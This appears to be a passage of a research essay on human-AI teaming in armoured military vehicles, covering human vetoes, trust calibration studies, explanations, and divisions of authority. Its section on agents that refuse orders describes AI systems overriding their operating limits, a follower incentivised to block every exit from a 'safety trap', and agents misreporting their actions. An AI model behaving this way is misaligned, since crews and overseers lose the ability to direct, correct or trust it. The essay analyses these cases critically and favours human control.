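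The argument is strongest for a narrow weapon that has a short range and operates briefly. The longer the weapon operates, the less reliable the commander's knowledge of the area becomes, since refugees on tractors could cross it an hour after launch. The argument is also hard to apply to a general-purpose agent with a vague order, because nobody can list everything the agent might do. Strictly speaking, the crew loses control of the weapon at launch, even when the launch is justified. Wood shows that this loss of control can be acceptable, but it still leaves the crew unable to protect the refugees.

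### Legitimacy

A more accurate agent could still damage an army's standing with the people it is supposed to protect. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, Sparrow imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint what they are doing there and hearing, "A computer told me to be here." Henschke expects civilians to distrust an invading force whose strategy came from an AI, even if the force obeyed every law of war.

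Neither has tested this, and Sparrow grants that an army might win people over if AI helped it kill fewer civilians. There is some evidence that legality alone won't win support. Lushenko surveyed US Army chaplains about drone strikes and found that their views of what was legal and what was moral could differ widely. Some strikes they considered legitimate got less support than one might expect.

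Legitimacy is a good reason to keep people in roles that civilians see, such as deciding whom to detain, but a much weaker reason to keep a human veto that increases civilian deaths. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) makes this objection, calling it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties than soldiers. It is hard to establish that they would, because the crew runs its own tests before the enemy has had a chance to respond.

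### Enemies and rare disasters

An agent that is wrong 2% of the time in tests may be wrong far more often once an enemy learns how to fool it. Suppose the gunner catches half of the agent's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct choices. In 1,000 ordinary decisions, the gunner corrects 10 errors and introduces 49. If a new decoy raises the agent's error rate to 30%, the same gunner corrects 150 errors and introduces 35, so the veto prevents 115 more errors than it causes.

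That is a case for keeping the veto as insurance, but if both kinds of error are equally harmful, the gunner's veto would help overall only if the enemy fooled the agent in more than about a quarter of missions. This estimate also assumes that the gunner still catches half of the errors during the deception, which is optimistic if the gunner relies on the same screen as the agent. Sparrow adds that people lose skills they don't use. An army that planned to return to human commanders if an enemy's machines began beating its own might find that those commanders had never fought a real war.

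Rare catastrophic errors make a stronger case for keeping the human's final say. Suppose an agent that advises on whether to launch a first strike is wrong once in a million decisions, and a wrong strike does a million times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If people catch half of the agent's errors, their veto helps even if they wrongly refuse nearly half of its correct recommendations. Testers also could not easily confirm the error rate, because they would need about three million realistic trials without an error to be reasonably sure that it was below one in a million.

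Sparrow, who takes the minotaur seriously, still insists that "You don't start a war on the basis of the choice of the machine." This seems right, because starting a war is irreversible and waiting usually does much less harm. The same reasoning supports requiring a human decision before an attack on a building that may shelter civilians. It gives much less support to requiring one before every interceptor launch, since refusing to fire can be just as irreversible as firing.

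### When the agent refuses

The question of who should have the final say also arises when the agent knows something that the crew does not. A guide dog refuses to lead its handler into the road if a car is coming. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that artificial teammates should sometimes refuse orders too. To do this, the agent must know its standing goals, such as keeping people safe, and interpret the immediate order. It must then infer the plan behind the order, check whether that plan conflicts with its standing goals or the order's aim, and choose a response.

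Suppose the commander orders the agent to cross a bridge, but the agent's sensors show that the bridge is cracked. If the agent understands that the commander wants to reach the far bank, it can propose a shallow crossing nearby. It should refuse only as a last resort, when there is no time to discuss the order or the commander hasn't understood the danger.

Mirsky describes degrees of disobedience that rise with the agent's autonomy. A low-level agent makes an unrequested correction. A more autonomous one ignores an unsafe command or takes over briefly, as a guide dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. At a still higher level, an agent breaks the limits on its own operation. Mirsky's example is a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. This last kind of disobedience in a weapon would undermine Wood's case, which depends on limits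 that the weapon cannot override.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a formal game. A leader proposes an action, and a follower either allows it or blocks it. A blocked action changes nothing. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell a harmful action from a merely unhelpful one. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm, while the follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless action. If a safe route to the goal exists, the players reach the goal when both play optimally.

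The game also has "safety traps", situations where the goal is out of reach and every harmless action leads only to another such situation. A follower that earns a point for each harmful order it blocks has an incentive to stay there forever. An agent with similar incentives might shelter the vehicle in a ravine and then refuse every way out as too exposed. Hornig and Mirsky assume that the follower always recognises danger, though they acknowledge that real systems make mistakes. They also assume that the surroundings never change, but in combat the ravine may become the most dangerous place to be.

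The veto condition also applies when the agent can refuse the commander's orders. Suppose 5% of the orders are mistaken and the agent catches 80% of those. If blocking a good order does as much harm as obeying a mistaken one, the agent's refusals help only if it blocks fewer than about 4% of the good orders. An enemy could push the agent over that limit by placing dummies dressed as friendly soldiers in the vehicle's path. Mirsky also warns that someone might exploit an agent's ability to disobey to get around the agent's safeguards.

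Mirsky recommends starting with fully cooperative settings such as guide robots, setting clear boundaries on what the agent may do alone, and leaving ultimate control with its human designers. A battlefield is far from fully cooperative. For now, an army could reasonably let an agent refuse a short list of actions that it can reliably recognise as harmful, such as driving into a person or firing into a protected zone. The F-16's collision avoidance system already overrides pilots in similarly limited cases. An agent that refuses should immediately tell the crew and give its reason, because a commander whose vehicle stops without explanation may assume it has broken down.

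## Can trust be matched to what the agent can do?

A gunner's veto is useful only if the gunner objects to the agent's mistakes much more often than to its correct choices. Trust calibration is meant to help people do this by matching their trust to what the agent can do. Researchers can measure the result fairly well, but several of their calibration methods mainly lead people to accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

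### Right on average, wrong in the hard cases

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. It adds two properties, resolution and specificity, because a good overall match is not enough.

Resolution is how well trust tracks differences in capability. If dust cuts the agent's accuracy from 95% to 60% and the gunner's trust falls only from 95% to 90%, the resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, a gunner might trust the agent to drive but not to identify vehicles at long range. With high temporal specificity, the gunner's trust would fall when the dust arrived and recover when it cleared.

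The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours without anyone intervening, then ran aground. The officers' trust may well have suited the system's usual performance, but it lacked temporal specificity, meaning that it did not adjust when the system malfunctioned.

An average can mislead, as an invented example shows. An agent labels 1,000 vehicles as friend or enemy. It is right about all 900 vehicles in the open and wrong about all 100 under camouflage netting, so it is right 90% of the time. Three gunners all know and believe the 90% figure.

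| Gunner's habit | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects one label in ten at random | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Rejects every label on a vehicle under netting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three gunners would score as perfectly calibrated on a questionnaire about the agent's overall accuracy. But the gunner who accepts every label is wrong in every hard case, and the one who rejects labels at random makes the most mistakes, despite accepting exactly 90% of them. The third gunner, who makes no mistakes, knows which cases the agent gets wrong as well as how often it is wrong.

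Lee and See list three kinds of information that support trust: performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The gunner could discover the problem with netting by noticing a run of errors, learning that the agent recognises vehicles by their outlines, or reading that its designers never meant it for forests. Past performance is the easiest to observe, but knowing the process or purpose lets a crew predict a failure it has never seen. The Patriot crews in Iraq would have benefited from knowing that engineers had adapted their system's automatic mode from one meant for an almost empty sky.

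### Two measures of reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure whether people rely on an AI in the right cases. Each person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The researchers count only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI was right.
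- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the gunner was wrong and the agent was right on 40 vehicles, and the gunner switched to the agent's answer on 30 of them. The gunner's reliance on the AI is 30/40, or 0.75. On another 10 vehicles, the gunner was right and the agent was wrong. The gunner kept the original answer on 4 of those, so self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40.

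The two scores also determine whether the gunner adds anything. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the person improves on the AI alone if

self-reliance × cases where only the person was right > (1 − AI reliance) × cases where only the AI was right

Here the left side is 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.25 × 40 = 10. The gunner corrected four of the agent's ten errors but rejected ten of its 40 correct answers, so together they got 34 of the 50 vehicles right, while the agent alone would have got 40.

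Even if this gunner learned to reject the agent's advice in all 10 cases where it is wrong, the gunner's total would only equal the agent's 40. Accepting right advice in 37 cases instead of 30 would, by itself, raise the total to 41. These sums treat all mistakes as equally harmful.

The measures leave out every case in which the gunner and the agent give the same answer, so an ambulance that both mistake for a troop carrier affects neither score. They also require someone to know the right answer, which is normal in training but rare in combat. A good agent makes few errors, which leaves few cases for estimating self-reliance. With ten cases, a self-reliance score of 0.40 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.74.

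### Should trust be the target at all?

Asking people how much they trust an agent is quicker than observing what they do, but their answers only moderately predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a questionnaire about trusting an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The scores may be even worse at predicting whether people followed the advice in the right cases.

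Raising trust can also do harm. Schemmer and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at rejecting its wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. For instance, someone may trust a system a lot just because it tends to agree with them.

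A person's general tendency to trust machines doesn't reliably predict poor monitoring either. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This is a single surprising result, but it suggests that an army should not screen out trusting recruits by assuming they will monitor poorly.

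Trust is particularly hard to measure among soldiers. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers who worked with armed drones and four-legged robots in war games, simulations and live exercises. The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones did not cover the stakes of battle. The answers fell into four groups, one of which made little sense as a measure of trust, and the researchers concluded that the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". One live-fire test ended when all three drones broke, which may have affected how much the soldiers trusted them.

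Frequent trust ratings during the task seem to work better. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people direct four or eight simulated drones to find and supply tornado survivors. The system recommended flight paths, whose quality switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could update a trust rating at any time. They followed recommendations more when they reported high trust, and their ratings were also related to how often they checked or rejected recommendations. Anyone who looked at the map could spot the poor paths, which might leave the search area or cross a no-fly zone, but a gunner often has no such map to check a label against.

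Good reliance is a better target than trust because it determines whether the crew fires at the right vehicle. Trust ratings can still help explain why reliance has gone wrong. Gunners who accept bad labels because they trust the agent too much need to learn where it fails, whereas those who distrust it but are too busy to check need less work. Trust also matters before there is any behaviour to measure, for instance when a commander decides whether to take the agent on a mission.

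### Showing the plan, the reasons and the likely outcome

The US Army Research Laboratory's Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model describes what an agent's display should show. Level 1 covers the agent's actions and plans, level 2 covers its reasoning, and level 3 covers the outcome it predicts and can include its uncertainty. For the driver agent, level 1 might be a line on the map, level 2 a note that the valley road offers cover, and level 3 an estimate of 12 minutes to the ridge, give or take four.

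Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe several tests of the model. In one, by Mercado and colleagues, people used uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats to defend a simulated base. In each of 24 scenarios, the agent offered two plans and recommended plan A. Other information showed that plan A was better in 63% of the scenarios and plan B in the rest. When the display added the agent's reasoning, participants wrongly accepted plan A less often and wrongly rejected it less often. The extra information did not slow them down or increase their workload.

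This is what calibration is supposed to achieve. Participants probably succeeded because they could compare the agent's reasons with other information they received. A gunner who sees only the agent's label and the reasons for it has less to compare them with.

Later experiments had mixed results. When researchers tested the display of uncertainty separately in the base-defence task, it improved people's decisions, especially their rejection of bad plans, but did not significantly raise their trust ratings. Trust ratings alone would therefore not have shown the benefit. In experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, adding uncertainty information had no clear benefit. Barnes and colleagues also report that short explanations of an agent's reasoning reduced over-reliance in a convoy task, while unnecessary information made people perform worse.

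A display cannot make up for an unreliable agent. In the US Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants watched a simulated squad whose robot sometimes misunderstood events. The robot always explained its actions, and in some trials also showed the logic behind its decisions. Participants who saw it make a mistake rated its reliability lower afterwards, even if it made no more mistakes, and seeing its logic did not prevent this. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they remained less confident in their own judgement of the robot.

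Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, because the error is evidence about the agent's reliability, though the laboratory presents the loss as a limit of transparency. The same applies to autonomous ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) found that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. That is a good outcome if the operators now understand that the ship's software handles small fishing boats badly.

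### Stated confidence

An agent could also attach a percentage to each label, so that the gunner knows which ones to check. The percentages must at least be accurate on average for this to work, but making them more accurate does not seem to help people much. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of experiments in which people did better when the AI's stated confidence was distorted, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were accurate. Raees and Papangelis list displays of AI uncertainty among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

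One explanation is that the person often knows something the AI does not. Suppose the agent labels 100 vehicles as enemy with 80% confidence, and 80 of them are. The gunner has heard on the radio that a friendly convoy is using the main road. Only 5 of the 25 vehicles on the road are enemy, while all 75 elsewhere are. The 80% figure is accurate for the whole group, but far too high for the vehicles on the road and too low for the rest.

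Nalisnick and colleagues call this the difference between coarse and fine calibration. An agent is coarsely calibrated if its confidence is right on average for a large group, and finely calibrated if it is right for small groups within it. They discuss a proposal by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez that the AI's confidence should also be accurate at each level of the person's confidence. The agent would then need a measure of the gunner's confidence before it reported its own. A gunner can enter this as a percentage in a laboratory, but a crew under fire will not stop to do so.

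### Explanations that persuade

Explanations often help people accept correct advice but seldom help them reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
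| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The increase in AI reliance was just about statistically significant, while self-reliance and trust barely changed. This is a modest success, since people accepted more right advice without clearly accepting more wrong advice. But even with explanations, they were not significantly more accurate with the AI than without it. The task was also unusually hard, because people are barely better than chance at spotting these fake reviews and the researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

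Other explanations did harm. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which used the same two measures, reports that explanations containing examples raised reliance on right advice compared with explanations that only pointed to important features. But people who saw examples had lower self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, by 1.0% to 24.6%. A gunner might likewise find the label "enemy" more convincing beside three pictures of similar enemy vehicles, even when the vehicle outside is friendly.

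In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single verdict, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. The gains did not come from better judgement of the advice, since people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Splitting the advice by type of data measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong advice. Designers who plan to show a gunner separate verdicts from the camera and the thermal sensor should test for this effect first.

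A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant difference between the decisions people made with and without explanations. That average probably includes both useful and harmful designs. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without checking its accuracy or logic. The paper proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because they should then reduce under-reliance and be read more critically. This is sensible for an agent that is usually right, but low trust is sometimes justified, and a persuasive explanation could then lead the gunner to trust bad advice. An agent may also misreport what it did, and a crew cannot calibrate its trust using a false account.

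### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing techniques make people think before they accept an AI's advice, which reduces their reliance on wrong advice. The simplest is to hide the AI's answer until the person has committed to their own. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few methods with a positive effect. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that Schemmer and colleagues cite, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An army that chose its displays by asking soldiers which they preferred might therefore pick one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

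People who commit to an answer first become attached to it and may then ignore good advice, as the quiz players did when they had to defend a team answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to how little people relied on the AI in their experiment, where those without explanations accepted correct advice less than a third of the time. Nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the same two-step procedure, so they may underestimate how much people over-rely on an agent whose label appears before they have looked at the vehicle.

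A crew also cannot identify every vehicle itself, since the agent is there to save it that work. One compromise would be to hide the agent's label on a random one in 20 vehicles until the gunner has answered. If each answer took ten seconds, this would add about eight minutes per 1,000 vehicles. It would keep the gunner in practice and record disagreements that instructors could check later. It would not protect the crew from wrong labels on the other 19.

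### Practising with failures

Letting people experience an agent's failures is more effective than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. They still did not check everything they should have, and the experiment was too small to show how much such training reduces serious mistakes.

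Instructors have to decide how many failures to include. If the real agent mislabels one vehicle in 1,000, a realistic exercise with 200 vehicles would contain no errors about 82% of the time, so the crew would usually learn nothing about how the agent fails. An exercise with 20 errors would teach the crew a great deal about this, but the crew might come away believing that one label in ten is wrong. The Army laboratory's robot experiment suggests that this impression could last. It seems best to use planned failures to teach the crew when the agent is likely to fail, and to tell them plainly that the true error rate is much lower.

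The errors used in training should also be hard to spot, since any gunner would already catch an obvious one, such as a bus labelled as a tank. Training should include friendly vehicles under netting, false signals, and cases where the agent is right and the gunner is likely to be wrong. Without the cases where the agent is right, crews would learn only to distrust it. Crews would also need immediate feedback comparing their record with the agent's, since this corrected the under-reliance in Dzindolet's experiments.

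*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes preparing each team before a mission. The team would fill in a trust survey, learn what the robots can do and where they may fail, and agree on how much autonomy each robot should have for each task. The aim is "trust satisficing", meaning trust that is good enough for the mission. This is easier to achieve than perfect calibration, and the agreed limits on the robots help achieve it. A crew that knows a robot is poor at identifying vehicles in woods can switch off that function before entering them.

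People will need different amounts of practice. Barnes and colleagues report that people's experience with video games, spatial ability and confidence in their own attention affected how they worked with agents. They recommend adapting training to the individual.

### Inferring trust from the body

A gunner in combat cannot keep filling in questionnaires, so some researchers are trying to infer trust from physiological signals. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of ten students who supervised a simulated robot arm on the International Space Station. The arm put items in the right place either 90% or 30% of the time, and the students moved a slider whenever their trust changed. Measures of coordination between brain regions predicted the slider's position better than the strength of activity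 in each region, but each student needed a separate model.

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates trust from brain activity, heart rate, breathing, sweating, eye movements and button presses. Twelve people monitored a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data and was right 67% or 84% of the time. The model accounted for about 64% of the variation in reported trust in trials not used to build it. The researchers had not tested it on new people, so an army could not assume that it would work on a gunner outside the study.

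In 2021, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme ran similar experiments in the air, using an L-29 jet trainer with cockpit sensors that recorded the pilot's physiological responses. Researchers hoped to tell whether the pilot trusted the AI from these responses and from how often the pilot looked up to check on the aircraft. A separate safety pilot flew the jet, following the AI's instructions. Flying adds noise to the measurements, because hard turns and fear change a pilot's heart rate and breathing whether or not the pilot trusts the AI.

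Better sensors may solve some of these problems, but they would not show whether a gunner's trust is justified. Both models learned to predict how much trust people reported, and a gunner may report high trust in a wrong label. To warn the gunner, the system would also need evidence that the agent was probably mistaken, and it could use that evidence to flag the label without measuring anyone's brain activity.

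### What a crew cannot learn from experience

An update can make a crew's knowledge of the agent obsolete. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which improving an AI made the human-AI team perform worse. This can happen when people have learned where the old version fails. If the old agent made 100 errors and the gunner could anticipate 80 of them, the gunner would miss 20. If a new version made 60 errors and the gunner could anticipate 10 of them, the gunner would miss 50. A higher accuracy figure in the release notes is therefore of little use to the crew, who need to know which kinds of vehicle the new version handles differently.

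When an agent rarely makes mistakes, a crew has little chance to learn how reliable it is, even if the agent never changes. If one agent is wrong once in 1,000 labels and another once in 10,000, the first has a 61% chance of making no mistakes over 500 labels and the second has a 95% chance. Most crews would see a perfect record from either agent, and would have no basis for trusting one ten times as much as the other.

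Crews would then have to rely less on their own judgement of an agent and more on that of organisations that can run far more tests. Lee and See point out that people already trust engineers in this way, without personal knowledge of an engineer's ability, because they know that engineers are educated and regulated. The comparison is encouraging, provided the testers are competent and honest and the agent faces conditions like those in the tests.

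The gunner may also be unable to judge an agent that is much better at the task. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern that a person could spot. If an agent's errors are all random and it is more accurate than the gunner, the gunner gets the most answers right by always accepting its labels. Checking the labels helps only if the gunner can recognise some situations where the agent tends to fail.

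Software could decide which cases to send to the gunner, but Nalisnick and colleagues show that the software would then have to determine whether the gunner or the agent is better in each case. It cannot fully determine this when the gunner relies on information it cannot observe, such as a conversation with a patrol that morning.

That kind of information is also the gunner's best reason to overrule a superior agent. A gunner who has just heard that a friendly convoy is on the road has evidence that the agent lacks, while one who only thinks a vehicle looks friendly is probably making a judgment that the agent makes better. Crews could therefore learn to ask what they know that the agent does not, which is much easier to answer in a few seconds than whether the agent is right. This question will become less useful as armies connect their agents to the radio network and give them the same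 orders and reports as the crew.

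## How should roles, authority and handovers be arranged?

Designers and commanders decide in advance who does which job, who may overrule whom, and how a job passes from the agent to a person. These decisions determine whether crew members can use what they know. A gunner who has heard that a friendly convoy is on the road, for example, can use that knowledge only if the agent waits for an answer or the gunner can correct the agent. Designers' and commanders' choices depend partly on whether they think of the agent as a teammate or a tool.

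### Teammate or tool?

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to two pioneers of interactive computing. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that takes part in decisions, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend people's own abilities.

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) argues that people control modern AI better by collaborating with it than by only supervising it. A supervisor sets a goal, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Supervisors can lose situation awareness or trust the system too much, and a fixed division of tasks can become unsuitable when the surroundings change. Supervision also tends to focus on how well the system performs and to neglect whether its actions are lawful and right.

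Tsamados and colleagues expect general-purpose models to make this worse because they work faster than anyone can check, behave unpredictably and are poor at recognising their own limits. A supervisor has only "negative control", the power to correct mistakes, while a collaborator also has "positive control" because they contribute to the agent's work throughout. In the armoured vehicle, a supervising commander would name a destination and watch for trouble. A collaborating commander would see that the agent favours the valley, tell it that refugees are camping there, and agree on another route with it before the vehicle moved.

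People and agents need a shared picture of the task, a way to tell each other when something changes, and conventions they develop by working together. They also need to make commitments. For example, if the agent commits to keeping the vehicle still for ten seconds, the gunner can aim, and any movement during that time is a sign of a fault or an attack.

The criticism of supervision is well supported, notably by the Patriot shootings, but there is much less evidence for collaboration. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that most experiments on teaming have used simulations and games over short periods, and that researchers have studied performance more than control. Collaboration might be no better than supervision, particularly for a crew too busy fighting to discuss routes.

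Some critics think the word "teammate" does harm. In *Can AI Make the Team* (Communications of the ACM), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls it a mistake to describe AI as a partner, because the word makes it sound human. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* (Tech Policy Press) argues that such language encourages misplaced trust and over-reliance, and hides developers' responsibility for these systems. A crew used to saying "the agent decided" may stop asking who set the agent's limits. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a human factors society's forum, adds that some researchers think agents understand too little about themselves and others to be teammates. The usual reply is that search-and-rescue teams work with dogs, which also lack human mental abilities.

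Little direct evidence exists on the effect of the word, and *What's in a Name?* (2026) warns that its use has spread faster than research on what it does. One result counts against the critics' fear that people will feel less responsible. In an experiment on discrimination in bank lending, described in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 on average when they worked with an AI, and at 40.8 when they worked with another person. The difference is small, however, and bank lending has little in common with operating a vehicle under fire.

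It seems best to adopt the useful practices of teamwork without relying on the word "teammate", because commitments and conventions work the same way whether an army lists the agent as a crew member or as equipment. Even RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), which favours treating AI as a teammate, advises leaders to establish accountability first and to start the AI on less critical tasks, as they would a new employee. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes calling the agent a "sidekick", which at least makes it clear that the human leads.

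### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is a fixed division of tasks, in which the agent always drives and the gunner always shoots. Everyone knows their job, and the army can train and test for it. It works less well when people do a task differently from how the designers expected. The National Academies quote Arterburn, an engineer who ran a project to give the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter computerised flight controls. The controls worked well on missions as the engineers understood them, but Army pilots in the simulator flew the same tasks in several different ways and felt the system was fighting them.

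A second option is to agree on plays, short plans that a person can call by name. Shively, Lachter and colleagues (2018), in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, describe something similar called a working agreement, which combines a goal, a procedure and a division of responsibility, and can include conditions. For example, when the commander calls "break contact", the agent might release smoke and reverse to the last cover while the gunner keeps firing, unless the rear sensors detect people behind the vehicle. The two-word call replaces several orders, and the crew has made the difficult choices before the fight. But somebody must have foreseen the situation, and the crew has to remember the plays and choose the right one under fire.

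Under adaptive autonomy, the division of work changes with the situation. For example, the agent may take on more when the crew is overloaded. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in a fighter simulator. Participants had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. They flew with no help, with a simple autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that recommended when it should take over. Participants could reject the AI's recommendations.

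| Average result | No help | Simple autopilot | AI recommends taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Strikes missed | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

These figures are promising but weak. Paul and colleagues don't give the number of participants, but the averages fit eight flights under each condition, which would mean only four people flying each condition twice. A bigger problem is that participants always flew first without help, then with the autopilot and then with the AI, before repeating the sequence. They had more practice by the time they flew with the AI, which might explain some of the improvement.

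Adaptive autonomy also has to let people know when the division of work has changed. If software detects that the gunner is overloaded and takes over a task without an alert, the gunner may not notice, but an alert would add to the overload. Shively and colleagues suggest letting the person trigger the change by voice or with a button. The gunner would then know about the change, but an overloaded gunner may not think to trigger it.

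Designers must also choose what the agent's authority should depend on. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planning team that had to weigh the military value of a cyberattack against the harm to civilians. In their model, the AI's authority changes at the rate

0.45 × *T* + 0.35 × *S* − 0.25 × *σ*

where *T* is the person's calibrated trust in the AI, *S* is how far the two share the same picture of the situation, and *σ* is uncertainty about the environment. At the start, *T* is 0.40, *S* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.35, so the rate is 0.18 and the AI gains authority. About half an hour into the simulation, trust collapsed and the AI lost its authority abruptly. No people took part, and Maathuis and Cools chose the weights themselves, so the simulation shows only what can follow from such a rule.

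A handover rule based on uncertainty can conflict with one based on workload. The first gives work back to people when the situation becomes confusing, while the second gives the agent more work when people are busy. In an ambush the crew is both busy and confused, so designers have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

The fourth approach starts from interdependence. For each task, designers ask what the crew and the agent must be able to observe, predict and direct in each other. Applied to the earlier example, in which the agent reverses away from a missile while two soldiers are sheltering behind the vehicle, the analysis might look like this:

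| | What the crew needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | A signal that it has detected a missile | Word that soldiers are behind the vehicle |
| Predict | Knowledge that it will reverse, and how far | Knowledge that the gunner is about to fire |
| Direct | A way to hold it in place with one press | A way to ask someone to check behind |

An interdependence analysis shows that the agent cannot drive safely without information that only the crew may have. A fixed division of tasks would miss this because it would only assign "driving" to the agent. Designers must, however, repeat the analysis for every important task and after every major update, and each new link between crew and agent adds something to a display or a conversation. Paul and colleagues used an interdependence analysis to design their AI, but did not compare it with a design made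 without one. The approach is sensible, but the claim that it helps is still based mostly on judgement.

### Five patterns of control on one mission

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, set out five patterns of meaningful human control. They argue that control is meaningful only if people have enough mental capacity to exercise it and the machine behaves predictably enough in its surroundings. Suppose the crew of the armoured vehicle has a small drone and must find out whether enemy tanks are hiding in a village.

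| Pattern | How the crew would search the village | What the people need |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | The gunner steers the drone and watches its video | Situation awareness and a reliable radio link |
| Distributed real-time control | The gunner steers, the commander watches the video, and an analyst at headquarters identifies the vehicles | A complete picture between them, and good communication |
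| Prior control | The crew programs an exact route, and the drone flies it in radio silence | The ability to anticipate what the drone will meet |
| Goal-based control | The crew orders the drone to find tanks, and it plans its own route | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the drone turns goals into actions |
| Human-machine teaming | The crew and the drone adjust the search together, making contact when needed | Justified trust that both will do the right thing and coordinate |

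Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend using the patterns lower in the table only for a compelling reason, because they need more sophisticated technology and make it harder to say who is responsible. Good reasons include jammed radios, a need for silence, very fast events, and more machines than people can steer.

In case the enemy jams the radio, the crew could program a route that avoids the village's sacred buildings, but this would not help if the drone met a funeral procession in the street. Van Diggelen and colleagues would count that as a possible loss of control, because the crew had failed to anticipate something morally important. A time limit makes it easier to anticipate what might happen. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles while it looks for enemy radars, searches for at most two hours, so its operator only has to predict events over that period.

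Under goal-based control, a broader goal leaves more decisions to the drone. If the crew tells it to "find tanks in this village", it chooses the route. An order to win the battle would leave it to choose almost everything, and the crew would have no realistic way to predict what it would do.

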